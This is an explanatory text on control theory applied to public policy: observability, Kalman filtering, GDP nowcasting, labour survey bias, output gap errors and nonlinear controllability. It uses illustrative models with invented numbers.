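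To form the dual of a diagram, reverse every arrow and replace measurements with inputs. Applied to the dual, Lin's test requires a path in the original diagram from every state variable to some measurement. It also requires that no set of variables feed into fewer nodes than it has members, a pattern called a contraction, which is the reverse of a dilation. An analyst can therefore use a method for choosing where to intervene in a network to choose where to measure it.

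A system can still pass one test and fail the other. In the model, controllability requires the allocation to affect automated investment (c), whereas observability requires automated investment to affect the allocation (a). At the base values, a is -0.2 and c is zero, so the legislature can work out the size of the automated sector but cannot change it.

### When a hidden mode matters

Suppose the office publishes only the allocation, so C = (0, 1, 0). With c = 0, services affect neither the allocation nor automated investment, so they are hidden. The office can still estimate them by guessing their starting level and running the model forward with the published allocation. The error in the estimate shrinks by 20% a year, so if services start 10 above the guess, the error is about 1 after ten years.

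A system is detectable if every hidden mode dies out by itself. Detectability is the dual of stabilisability. The model with only the allocation measured is detectable but not observable.

The system is not detectable if the office measures only services, a is zero, and automated investment grows by 5% a year. Any initial error in the estimate of automated investment also grows by 5% a year, and the office cannot correct it from measurements of services.

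Inputs can also set off growth that the measurements miss. Lall's *Kalman canonical form* describes a system in which the same input drives two growing quantities, but only the slower-growing one is measured. Similarly, a mortgage subsidy might raise both house building and household debt. A government that tracks only building could end the subsidy once building returns to normal, without knowing that the debt is still growing.

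### Kalman's four parts

Kalman (1963) combined the two tests in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* to divide any linear system into four parts. He credited Gilbert's earlier paper, *Controllability and Observability* (1963), as instrumental in establishing the result. The last column below applies the division to automated investment in the model, with d = 0.9 and only services measured.

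| Part | Social illustration | Automated investment, if |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable and observable | Pensions that parliament sets and the public accounts report | c and a are both nonzero |
| Controllable but not observable | Loneliness that depends on rural bus subsidies, in a country that surveys only incomes | c is nonzero, a is zero |
| Observable but not controllable | The world grain price, which a small country sees in its import bill | c is zero, a is nonzero |
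| Neither | Private faith, where the state neither influences religion nor collects figures that depend on it | c and a are both zero |

The parts are often combinations of variables. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit with two state variables, where the input changes only one combination of them and the measurement depends on another. The two regions with equal grants would be a similar case if the national office published only the gap between them, which the grants cannot change.

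Kalman's main result is that a system's measured responses to its inputs, starting from rest, identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. This limits what economists can learn by estimating a policy's effects from unexpected decisions. In the model with c = 0, the effects of one extra unit of spending on services are the same for every value of a and d. Economists studying only these effects could not distinguish an automated sector that is fading from one that grows by 5% a year at households' expense. The level of services would show the difference, so economists also need to explain the changes in services that policy did not cause.

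### Recovering only some quantities

An office may need to know only certain quantities, z = Fx. A system is functionally observable if the record determines these quantities, even if it does not determine the whole state. The condition is:

```
rank [O; F] = rank O
```

Here [O; F] is O with the rows of F added underneath. Fernando gives a short proof. If v is a hidden direction, the states x and x + v produce the same record. The record can therefore determine Fx only if Fv = 0 for every hidden direction v. Conversely, if this holds, any two states with the same record have the same Fx.

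When the office publishes only the allocation and the other coefficients have their base values, O has rank 2. Adding the row (0, 0, 1) for automated investment leaves the rank at 2, so the office can recover automated investment. Adding (1, 0, 0) for services raises the rank to 3, so the office cannot recover services.

In *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test on diagrams. If every target has a link to itself, the test requires only that a path lead from each target to some measured node. They applied the test to networks of chemical reactions in living cells. Observing the whole network would mean monitoring 8–16% of the chemicals, but if only a randomly chosen 1% were targets, sensors on 0.17–0.24% of the nodes were enough. Like Lin's test, this method ignores the strengths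 of the connections, so a target could pass even if its effect on the sensors were too weak to be useful.

The paper's closest example to public policy is a simulated epidemic in US cities connected by flights. Many cities tested too few people to know how many were infected. The method used death counts from 4 cities to estimate infections in 15 others, although the data did not determine the full state of the epidemic. Its predictions of when infections would peak were much more accurate than those of simulations that started from arbitrary guesses and received no further data. However, the method used the same model that generated the epidemic, whereas a health ministry would also have to estimate contact rates and travel between cities.

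The same approach can detect false data. In a simulated power grid, Montanari and colleagues replaced one sensor's readings with those of a neighbouring point. By estimating the true value from many different sets of the other sensors, they could reliably detect the deception after about a quarter of a second. Official statistics allow similar checks. If services in the model imply an allocation of 4 but the government reports 6, either the figures are false or the model is wrong.

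### Why seeing a target can be harder than steering it

The duality between controllability and observability does not generally extend to selected targets. If a quantity is functionally observable, it is also controllable as a target in the dual system, but the reverse is not always true. Montanari and colleagues show this with a seven-node network in their 2023 paper on target controllability.

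The national agency with two regional offices is a simpler example. By setting the agency's budget, the government can bring the northern office's funds to any level if it doesn't mind where the southern office's funds end up. Suppose the flow runs the other way, so that both offices report their spending to the agency, which publishes only the total. If the total is 100, the north may have spent 60 and the south 40, or the north 70 and the south 30. The government can therefore steer the north's funds without controlling the south's, but it can't find out what the north spent without separating the two offices' spending.

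The 2023 paper proves that the reverse holds for almost all connection strengths if every target has a link to itself. For instance, suppose the northern office repeats half its spending the following year and the southern office repeats none. If neither starts any new spending, the second year's total comes entirely from the north, so doubling it gives the north's first-year spending.

*Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) gives an exact condition for any set of targets. The changes in the targets that come from the visible part of the state must be perpendicular to those that come from the hidden part. With a single target, this means only one of the two parts can affect it.

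### Whether the targets reveal the rest of the economy

Preston and Pagan applied observability to the targets of economic policy instead of to published statistics. Their chapter *Observability properties of dynamic policy models* (1982) contrasts controllability, which is about whether a suitable policy exists, with observability, which is about whether a given path of the targets could have come from only one path of the whole economy.

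A government can therefore meet its targets every year without knowing what else is happening. If its only target is average services in the two regions, it can meet that target every year however large the gap between the regions. In the three-variable model, by contrast, services and the legislature's decisions together determine everything else, as long as a is not zero.

### What the algebra assumes

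The test assumes that whoever analyses the record knows the inputs, which here are the legislature's yearly decisions. When the legislature held services at 2.5 against a growing automated sector, each year's decision was 0.4 + 0.2 x3. A finance ministry that saw a decision of 1.81 in year 40 could therefore work out that automated investment was about 7, but a voter who knew only that services were still 2.5 could not work this out.

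*Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) covers systems in which unknown inputs move the state while the measurements stay at zero. Its stricter rank test treats the inputs as additional unknowns, and it reduces to Kalman's test when there are no unknown inputs and the aim is to recover the whole state. Darouach works in continuous time, but the same algebra applies to yearly steps. If the legislature's decisions are secret, the voter can still recover the allocation from services but cannot recover automated investment, because a large sector offset by extra spending looks the same as no sector and no extra spending. Publishing the allocation would not help, because the allocation combines both effects.

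The model also has to be right. Suppose a is really -0.1, but the office believes it is -0.2. From services of 10, 10 and 9.2, the office still infers automated investment of 5, although the true level is 10. If the model omits another drain on the budget, such as the cost of an ageing population, the office will also attribute its effect to automated investment. A longer record can expose some of these mistakes. At the base values, for example, automated investment should shrink by 10% a year, so an estimate that stays constant would contradict the model.

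Finally, the published figure has to keep measuring the same thing. Suppose the office starts to count online appointments as household services in the third year, which raises the figure from 9.2 to 9.7. Anyone who applies the old formula will conclude that automated investment was zero instead of 5. The matrix C no longer describes what the office measures, but a rank test that uses the old C will still give rank 3. The same error could arise without any announcement if, say, the software that records appointments began to classify them differently.

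## Estimating the state from late and noisy statistics

The observability test assumes exact figures, but real statistics contain errors, arrive late and are later revised. If each service figure in the three-variable model has an independent error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 0.1, the error in the inferred level of automated investment has a standard deviation of about 1.8, when the true level is 5. A statistical office can get a more accurate estimate by combining each new figure with what it already knew, usually with a Kalman filter.

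### Predict, compare, correct

To apply the filter, an analyst predicts the state from the last estimate, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. This fraction, called the gain, depends on the variances (average squared errors) of the prediction and the measurement.

Suppose an office predicts that employment is 1 above its baseline, with a variance of 1. A survey then puts it at 3, with an error variance of 3:

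```
gain          = 1 / (1 + 3)         = 0.25
new estimate  = 1 + 0.25 × (3 - 1)  = 1.5
new variance  = (1 - 0.25) × 1      = 0.75
```

The survey gets a quarter of the weight because its variance is three times as large. The new estimate is still more accurate than either source alone.

The office then uses the model to predict next year. If only unforeseen events change employment, and a year of such events has a variance of 0.25, the prediction is 1.5 with a variance of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The gain is therefore 0.25 again and stays there as long as the survey continues.

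If the survey had not taken place, the gain would be zero, because a missing figure has the same effect as one with infinite error variance. The estimate would stay at 1 and its variance would not fall to 0.75. A year later the variance would be 1.25, and after another missed survey it would be 1.5.

A low gain makes the estimate slow to change. If employment jumps and stays at its new level, the estimate reflects on average 25% of the jump after one survey, 44% after two and 68% after four. With a higher gain, the office would notice the jump sooner but would also react more to survey errors. If the model and the variances are right, no other linear method has a lower average squared error.

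With several state variables, the gain is a matrix:

```
gain = N C' (C N C' + V)^(-1)
```

Here C' is the transpose of C, V holds the variances of the measurement errors, and N holds the variances and covariances of the prediction errors. A covariance measures how much the errors in two quantities tend to vary together. The office can use the covariances to estimate quantities that nobody measures. In the three-variable model, services tend to fall below the prediction when automated investment is higher than the office thought, so the office raises its estimate of automated investment when the service figure is lower than predicted.

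### Nowcasting GDP

Central banks set interest rates before they know how much the economy produced in the current quarter. They have to estimate it, or "nowcast" it, from monthly figures that come out on different days and cover different months. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) presents a method for doing this with about 200 US series from 35 releases a month.

They used a dynamic factor model, which treats every series as a mixture of a few hidden factors plus its own noise. Two factors were enough, because output, jobs, orders and sales mostly rise and fall together. The factors are the state, the 200 series are the measurements, and an equation like those in the Kalman filter describes how the factors change each month.

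The method first estimates the model's coefficients from the months for which every series is complete. It then applies a version of the Kalman filter to all the data, including the latest months, for which some series lack figures. Each missing figure is assigned an infinite error variance, so the filter gives it no weight. Finally, a regression converts the estimated factors into an estimate of GDP growth.

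A release changes the nowcast only to the extent that it differs from the model's prediction. Giannone and colleagues call this difference "news" in a 2005 version of the paper. In the employment example, the survey figure was 3 and the news was 2. If two releases always contained the same information, only the earlier one would contain news.

A statistic's timing matters as much as its content. The Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of businesses greatly improved the nowcast because it was one of the first releases about the current month. Industrial production, a direct measure of output, added almost nothing because it arrived later.

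Giannone and colleagues tested the model on 1995 to 2004 against a naive forecast of constant growth. The model became more accurate than the naive forecast only after the jobs report came out in the second month of the quarter. In forecasts of later quarters, neither the model nor professional forecasters did better than the naive forecast. The test used revised data from 2005, so it left out the errors in the figures that forecasters had at the time.

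The Atlanta Federal Reserve's GDPNow predicts each component of US GDP separately from monthly data and adds the components up. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as transparent and updated almost daily. GDPNow's errors can still be large. Its last estimate for the first quarter of 2025 was an annualised fall of 2.7%, while the first official figure was a fall of 0.3%. Part of the gap arose because traders had rushed gold into the country, which raised recorded imports, but GDP leaves out most of this trade. A version adjusted for gold estimated a fall of 1.5%.

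Machine-learning methods have beaten factor models in some tests. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas that found this for US GDP when both methods used the same data, and *Generalisation Bounds* cites a similar result for Dutch GDP, obtained with large collections of decision trees. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), on Singapore's GDP, criticises factor models because the choice of factors is partly arbitrary and too many variables make the results unstable. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) argues that factor models remain competitive when one stable common pattern dominates and many recent figures are missing, while machine learning helps when relationships have thresholds or change often. A policymaker needs more than an accurate GDP nowcast, because a rule that responds to the whole state also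 requires estimates of the hidden variables.

### Unemployment and shrinking surveys

Statistical offices use similar models to estimate unemployment from small samples. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses them for individual states, and Statistics Netherlands has used them for its monthly national figures since 2010. Their surveys interview the same households several times, so an unusual sample distorts the results for months. The models include this sampling error as part of the state, which helps separate it from real changes in unemployment.

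The share of US households that respond to the main labour survey fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020 and below 70% in 2024, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026). The federal government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey, so that month has no official unemployment rate. A filter can predict the missing rate, but it cannot recover the information the interviews would have provided.

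Britain's problems have lasted longer. Response to its Labour Force Survey fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) then temporarily stopped producing estimates from the survey, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026). In early 2026 the response rate in Great Britain was back up to 25.1%, and the number of households interviewed had risen to 29,287 from a low of about 14,000.

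Doubling a sample reduces random error by about 30%, but does not reduce bias from who chooses to respond. According to ONS figures, people in their twenties, unemployed people and those in households of six or more are especially likely to drop out. Weighting can correct for age and region, but not for a difference in employment between respondents and non-respondents of the same age and region.

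This bias can make employment unobservable. Suppose employment and the survey's bias are two state variables that both persist from year to year, and the survey measures their sum. Both rows of the observability matrix are then (1, 1), so its rank is 1, and repeating the survey cannot separate the two. A second source that measures employment without this bias adds the row (1, 0) and raises the rank to 2.

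Payroll tax records come close to being such a source, although they leave out the self-employed. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes ONS research that linked these records to survey responses and adjusted the weights. The adjustment lowered estimated employment at the peak of the pandemic, when employees were apparently over-represented, and raised it from 2022 to 2024. It added 0.8 percentage points to the employment rate for early 2024 but made little difference for 2025. The ONS treats the results as experimental and has not revised its official figures.

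A survey that becomes more accurate can show growth that didn't happen. If it understates the employment rate by 0.8 points one year and is accurate the next, it will show a rise of 0.8 points even if the true rate hasn't changed. In October 2026, the UK survey indicated that the number of employees had risen by 314,000 over the past year, but according to payroll records it had fallen by 92,000. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the ONS said improvements to the survey had probably raised its growth figures temporarily. A month later, official unemployment fell to 4.6% while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose. The politician Chris Curtis complained in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* (2026) that ministers were getting blame and credit for changes that might not have happened.

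The ONS is developing a mainly online replacement survey and will decide in July 2027 whether to switch to it that November, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul To 2027* (2026). For now, the Office for Statistics Regulation finds that the national estimates are more precise than before, but that the sample is still too small for detailed regional analysis. In November 2026 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, conceded that slow data sharing between government departments had held back progress, according to UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026). Better sharing would give statisticians more second sources like the payroll records.

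### Observable quantities that stay uncertain

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and its trend or potential output. Central banks often want to raise interest rates when output is above potential and lower them when it is below, but nobody measures potential output directly.

Here is a small model, again with invented numbers. The trend carries over fully from year to year, 80% of the gap does, and the office measures only their sum, which is output:

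```
A = [ 1   0   ]      C = [ 1   1 ]      O = [ 1   1   ]
    [ 0   0.8 ]                             [ 1   0.8 ]
```

O has rank 2, so the model is observable. If no shocks hit the economy, a 0.2 fall in output would mean the gap had been 1 the year before.

Now suppose the trend and the gap each receive a yearly shock with a variance of 1. If output is 1 above the prediction, either of them may have risen. Without any data, the best guess is a gap of zero, and the standard deviation of the error is 1.67. An endless record of perfectly accurate output figures up to the current year reduces this only to 1.49. Later figures help a little because a rise in the gap fades and a rise in the trend does not. But with unlimited later figures, the standard deviation is still 1.36. The rank test cannot detect this problem because it leaves out shocks.

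*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) tested eight methods of estimating the US output gap, the difference between actual output and its trend. It applied each method to the data available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997, then compared the results with estimates made in 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves, and they persisted, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next. Adding inflation data to the models did not make the estimates more reliable.

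Most of the revisions came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, before later data are available, rather than from corrections to the output data. Orphanides and van Norden point out that revisions give only a lower bound on the error. In the small model, the typical revision is about 0.6, less than half the typical error of the first estimate.

*The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that the Fed's more recent estimates of the gap no longer tend to be too low, as they did in the 1980s, but that the revisions are still as large as the gap itself. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates* argues that such estimates can still be useful if economists publish the whole range of likely values. Knowing that the gap is probably between -3 and 1 helps a central bank even if the midpoint turns out to be wrong.

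The neutral interest rate, at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, is even harder to estimate because its effects are weak. Suppose that each percentage point by which the actual rate exceeds the neutral rate lowers the next quarter's output gap by 0.1 points, while other shocks to the gap have a standard deviation of 1 point. Even with exact data on the gap, it would take 100 quarters, or 25 years, to estimate a constant neutral rate with a standard error of one point, and the neutral rate could easily change in that time.

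### The output gap in the 1970s

US inflation rose sharply in the 1970s, and many economists blamed the Federal Reserve for keeping interest rates too low. One standard of comparison is a rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

```
interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 (inflation - 2) + 0.5 (output gap)
```

With modern data, the Taylor rule gives much higher interest rates for the 1970s than the Federal Reserve set. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) recalculated them from figures published at the time and got results close to the actual rates.

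Most of the difference came from the output gap. The official estimate was too pessimistic by about 2 points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975. Since the gap has a weight of one half in the rule, these errors lowered the recommended rate by about 1 point in 1969 and more than 5 in 1975. If inflation is 6% and the true gap is zero, the rule gives a rate of 10%, but a policymaker who believes the gap is -10% would set 5%.

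Several mistakes contributed:

- Officials expected potential output to keep growing as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. They assumed growth of 4.3% a year in 1970 and lowered this to 3% only in 1979. Actual output grew by an average of 2.8% a year from 1970 to 1998. An excess of 1.5 points a year adds up to 7.5 points in five years.
- They assumed that unemployment could fall to 4% without causing inflation, while modern estimates for the period are about 6%. By the rule of thumb they used, this alone made the gap look 6 points too negative.
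- Early figures understated output after the recessions of 1970 and 1974. This may account for as much as 5 points of the error in 1975, so data revisions mattered more then than they usually do.

These errors overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The match between the rule and actual policy weakens the claim that following the rule would have prevented the inflation. It does not prove that the Federal Reserve thought in these terms, since political pressure for low rates could have produced a similar policy.

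### Cautious policy and separate design

In the 1970s, policymakers responded strongly to bad estimates. Policymakers who allow for errors in the data respond late instead. Conrad (1977), in *Imperfect Observation and Systematic Policy Error*, simulated this delay with a quarterly model of the US economy. He estimated the errors in economic data from past revisions, then gave the model one shock at a time and calculated the best response for a policymaker who trusted the data completely and for one who used a Kalman filter.

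After a rise in house building, the policymaker with exact data cut the money supply by $8.4 billion in the first quarter, while the one using the filter cut it by $0.9 billion. House building figures were so unreliable that the filter treated most of the rise as error. The filter underestimated the effect on national output by $1.06 billion in the first quarter, $0.59 billion in the second and $0.13 billion in the fourth. For everyday consumer spending, where the data were better, the cuts were $17.7 billion with exact data and $15.5 billion with the filter.

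After an unexpected rise in employment, the two policies even moved in opposite directions. Prices had fallen slightly, so the right response was a small expansion. But the filter used the pattern of past errors in employment and prices to estimate that prices had risen slightly, so the policymaker tightened.

Conrad concludes that anyone judging policymakers should consider how reliable the available figures were, not only what they showed, because the right response depends on both. When the data are poor, delaying may be the best response even if it looks like indecision.

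His calculation relies on the separation principle. Under this principle, the best policy combines a filter that estimates the state with a rule that responds to the estimate, and the rule is the same one that would be best with exact data. A finance ministry could therefore design the rule while a statistical office designs the filter.

A one-variable example shows why this works. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and suppose the government wants to minimise the expected square of x(t+1). If its estimate is s with variance T, then:

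```
expected loss = (s + u)² + T
```

The best decision is u = -s, whatever T is. With the earlier estimate of 1.5 and variance of 0.75, the government sets u = -1.5 and has an expected loss of 0.75. Better data would reduce the loss but not change the rule. The decision also does not affect the accuracy of later estimates, because the office knows u and can subtract its effect.

The principle applies to estimates that already allow for uncertainty. In the small output gap model, the true gap has a standard deviation of 1.67, but the filter's estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.74, because the filter attributes much of each surprise to the trend. A central bank can respond fully to such an estimate, but it will overreact if it responds fully to a cruder one, as the Taylor rule did with the official gaps of the 1970s.

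The principle also requires a linear model with known coefficients and a quadratic loss. If a government must keep services above a legal minimum, it needs a safety margin that depends on the quality of its data. With a variance of 0.75, it would have to aim about 1.7 above the minimum to be 97.5% sure of meeting it. If the coefficients are uncertain, a larger policy change may reveal more about them, so decisions affect what the government learns. Budget decisions also affect what it learns when the budget pays for the surveys.

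Separate design can also fail when several decision-makers have different information. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen gave an example with a linear model and a quadratic loss in which two controllers act in turn, and the second has only a noisy measurement of the state after the first has acted. The best policy is nonlinear because the first controller can use its action to signal to the second. A finance ministry and a central bank that do not share their data are in a similar position. The bank may learn about the economy from the budget, so the ministry has to consider what the bank could infer from the budget as well as the budget's direct effects.

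## Testing systems that are not linear

Kalman's tests assume that effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes, which is often untrue of societies. A bank can lose deposits slowly for months before a sudden run, and a new bus line attracts few passengers until the buses come often enough to rely on. The usual way to test such a system is to linearise it, that is, to replace it near one point with its best linear approximation.

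### What linearisation guarantees

In continuous time, a nonlinear system has the form dx/dt = f(x, u), where dx/dt is the state's rate of change. The analyst picks an equilibrium, a state that the system keeps under some constant input. The entries of A are the slopes of f at that point with respect to each state variable, and the entries of B are the slopes with respect to each input.

If the linear approximation of a nonlinear system at an equilibrium is controllable, the system itself is controllable near that equilibrium. Sussmann (1987), in *A General Theorem on Local Controllability*, describes this as the first result on the local controllability of nonlinear systems. Liu and Barabási add that small adjustments to the inputs are enough. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) give a version for planned paths. If the linear approximation along the path is controllable, small changes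 to the plan can take the system from any point near the start to any point near the end.

The earlier tests therefore still work for an economy that stays close to its usual state or to a multi-year budget plan, but the theorem does not establish how close is close enough.

### A push that stalls

Suppose x measures how widely people pay a certain tax. At -1 most people evade it, and at +1 nearly everyone pays. People tend to do what others do, and the tax office can add enforcement u, up to a limit of 0.3 in either direction. With invented numbers and time in years:

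```
dx/dt = x - x³ + u
```

Without enforcement, x moves to -1 from any negative starting value and to +1 from any positive one. Near -1 the slope of x - x³ is -2, so the linear approximation is:

```
d(x+1)/dt = -2 (x+1) + u
```

The system has one state variable, which the input affects directly, so the rank is 1 and it passes the test. The tax office can adjust compliance near -1 but cannot raise it to +1, because enforcement would have to exceed 0.385 to get past x = -0.58, where x - x³ falls to -0.385.

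| Constant enforcement | Result, starting from x = -1 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Compliance stalls at about -0.79 |
| 0.4 | Compliance passes 0 after about 17 years |
| 0.5 | Compliance passes 0 after about 5 years |

Better timing would not help an office limited to 0.3, because compliance at -0.58 falls even under full enforcement. Some opinion models, in which people ignore views far from their own, stall in a similar way.

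The rank test fails here partly because it ignores the limit on u. If the office applies that limit to the linear approximation, it correctly finds that it cannot reach +1. But the approximation also implies that keeping compliance at +1 would take enforcement of 4 forever. In the nonlinear model, enforcement of 0.5 for about five years would be enough, after which compliance would continue to +1 and stay there without enforcement.

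A linear model cannot represent this kind of lasting change. *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011) points out that a non-singular linear system has at most one stable state, whereas food webs and power grids often have several.

### Tipping points and lock-in

The tipping point is 0.385, and a slightly larger push moves the system to a different stable state. Anyone whose largest push is smaller than 0.385 is locked in to the current state.

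The same limit on enforcement can be high enough to prevent a collapse but too low to reverse one. Suppose compliance starts at +1 and outside pressure, such as a new way to hide income, pushes it down. With enforcement of 0.3, the office can keep compliance high as long as the pressure stays below 0.685. If the pressure exceeds this for long enough, compliance falls to the low state. Even if the pressure then disappears, enforcement of 0.3 cannot restore it.

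Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a similar argument about regulation. They compare regulation to pandemic lockdowns, which work best early, when governments know least. By the time a regulator understands a technology, they argue, intervention may no longer be effective. This argument relies on analogy and applies only where a tipping point exists. In a system with a single stable state, waiting for better data does not cause lock-in.

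### A controllable system that fails the linear test

Linearisation can also miss control that exists. Let x1 be a public agency's capacity, x2 its total spending so far and x3 the results it has delivered, all as deviations from a baseline. The government sets the rates at which capacity and spending change:

```
dx1/dt = u1
dx2/dt = u2
dx3/dt = x1 u2
```

Extra money produces extra results only when capacity is above the baseline. The model includes only this joint effect. If capacity or spending also affected results separately, the model would usually pass the linear test.

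At the baseline x1 is zero, so the linear approximation of the third equation is dx3/dt = 0. A is then zero and the rank of K is 2, which implies that the government cannot influence results. But it can, by changing capacity and spending in the right order:

| Step | Capacity | Total spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise capacity by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spend 0.1 more than the baseline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
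| Lower capacity by 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Spend 0.1 less than the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Capacity and total spending are back where they started, but results are 0.01 higher, because the agency spent the extra money while its capacity was high and saved it while capacity was normal. If the government spends first, then raises capacity, cuts spending and finally lowers capacity, results end up 0.01 lower.

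### Lie brackets and Chow's theorem

The Lie bracket predicts the effect of such a loop. Each input moves the state in a direction that may depend on the state itself. Here the directions are g1 = (1, 0, 0) for capacity and g2 = (0, 1, x1) for spending. Their bracket is:

```
[g1, g2] = (∂g2/∂x) g1 - (∂g1/∂x) g2
```

The matrix ∂g2/∂x shows how g2 changes with each state variable. Its only non-zero entry is a 1 in the third row and first column, because the third component of g2 is x1. The matrix ∂g1/∂x is zero. So [g1, g2] = (0, 0, 1), which is the direction the linear test missed. Together g1, g2 and the bracket have rank 3.

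If each of the four steps lasts a time τ with inputs of size 1, the loop moves the state by approximately τ² times the bracket. With τ = 0.1, the gain is 0.01, as in the table. Halving the length of each step would quarter the gain. Raising results by 1 with steps of length 0.1 would take 100 loops.

Drivers use the same principle to park. Liu and Barabási describe a car that cannot move sideways in the linear approximation. Steering, driving, steering back and reversing produce a new movement they call "wriggle". Combining wriggle and drive in the same way produces a sideways "slide". With these two brackets the rank is full everywhere, so the driver can put the car in any position.

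By Chow's theorem, full rank at every state is enough for control, where the rank also counts brackets of brackets. The theorem applies only to systems that can travel every path backwards as well as forwards, a property that Sussmann calls "somewhat unnatural". The agency model has this property because nothing moves without an input and both inputs can be negative.

### Systems that move by themselves

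Most social systems change even when nobody steers them. This part of their motion is called drift, and it may be impossible to reverse. When it is, full rank guarantees only accessibility, which means the reachable states fill a region with as many dimensions as the state space. The starting point may lie on the edge of that region, so some neighbouring states may be out of reach.

Liu and Barabási give this example:

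```
dx1/dt = x2²
dx2/dt = u
```

Suppose x2 is the difference between a benefit and what people have come to expect, and x1 is the total cost of adjusting to such differences. Paying too much and paying too little both add to the cost. The drift is f = (x2², 0) and the input direction is g = (0, 1). The bracket [g, [f, g]] is (-2, 0), so the rank is 2 and the system is accessible, even though no policy can reduce the cost.

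Replacing x2² with x2³ makes x1 rise when x2 is positive and fall when x2 is negative. MIT OpenCourseWare gives this as an example of a system that is locally controllable although its linear approximation is not. Both systems have the same linear approximation at zero, so the linear test cannot distinguish them.

Sussmann's theorem guarantees local control if the rank is full and simpler good brackets can offset every bad one. A bracket is bad if it contains the drift f an odd number of times and each input direction an even number of times, and good otherwise. Reversing an input does not reverse the movement a bad bracket produces. For example, [g, [f, g]] is bad because it contains f once and g twice. In the system with x2³, the missing direction comes from a bracket with three copies of g, so the government can move either way along it. A system that fails the theorem's condition may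 still be controllable.

For some classes of nonlinear system, a computer can check accessibility in a reasonable time, but checking controllability is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large cases. Liu and Barabási expect only weaker properties, such as accessibility, to be testable in large networks.

### Which measures a government can undo

Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, include social systems among those their equations can describe. They warn that accessibility "need not be symmetric", so a system may be able to go from one state to another but not return. Full rank in their test shows only that neighbouring states are connected by a chain of movements, some of which may run backwards in time. In linear systems, this weaker property is equivalent to controllability.

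Anyone applying the bracket test to a government has to ask which of its measures it can reverse. Suppose the agency's staff have jobs for life, so the government can raise capacity but not lower it. The rank is still 3, because the test treats a one-way measure as reversible. This overstates the government's control, since it can never return to a state with less capacity. If the analyst counts only spending, which is reversible, the rank falls to 1, which understates that control.

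Repealing a measure resets the input but may not return the society to its earlier state. A central bank can cut its interest rate a month after raising it, but firms that closed in the meantime may not reopen. A parliament can restore protection to a forest it opened to logging, but the felled old trees are gone. A government that publishes private records can delete them from its website but cannot make readers forget them.

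In the tax model, even a temporary law can have permanent effects. If strict enforcement raises compliance past zero before the law expires, compliance stays high afterwards. This helps a tax office, but if emergency powers destroy a free press, the damage could outlast the emergency in the same way.

### Observing a nonlinear system

Hermann and Krener also extended the observability test. An analyst writes the measurement and its successive rates of change as functions of the state, then calculates the slope of each function with respect to every state variable. Each function's slopes form one row of a matrix. If the matrix has full rank, the measurements can distinguish a state from its close neighbours. For a linear system, this matrix is the observability matrix O.

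Distinguishing nearby states may not be enough, because distant states can still look the same. A clock face, which is essentially one of Hermann and Krener's examples, distinguishes 3:00 from 3:05 but not 3:00 today from 3:00 tomorrow. Similarly, an office might publish how far a region's income is from the national average, but not whether it is above or below. The figure would show small changes in the region's position, but a rich region and a poor one could have identical records.

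In a nonlinear system, policy can determine what an office can learn about the state. In a linear system, what it can learn does not depend on the inputs, as long as it knows them. Suppose the office in the agency model measures only results, which change at the rate dx3/dt = x1 u2, where x1 is capacity relative to the baseline and u2 is extra spending. When extra spending is zero, results stay flat whatever the capacity, so the office learns nothing about capacity from them. If the government spends an extra 0.1 a year and results rise by 0.02 a year, capacity must be 0.2 above the baseline.

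Liu and Barabási give an example in which no input helps to tell two states of a system apart. A social equivalent is an office that records only its total of closed cases, which is the number of staff multiplied by the cases each one closes. A hundred people who close two cases each produce the same record as fifty who close four each, if both teams grow at the same rate. Keeping the record for longer would not show which team the office has, but counting the staff would.

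Symmetry between parts of a system can also hide information and weaken control. *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks*, by Whalen and colleagues, tested this in simulated networks of three nerve cells. Because the rank can change as the state changes, they used an index from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no test. A network in which all three cells were interchangeable was among the hardest to control. When two cells were mirror images, an input to the third gave no control over the network. But a ring in which each cell affected the next remained controllable.

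The two identical regions with equal grants have the mirror problem even if they respond nonlinearly. The mirror symmetry disappears if the government influences only one region and that region influences the other. Whalen and colleagues studied networks of only three nodes, and large real networks are rarely so symmetric.

### Switching a network between stable states

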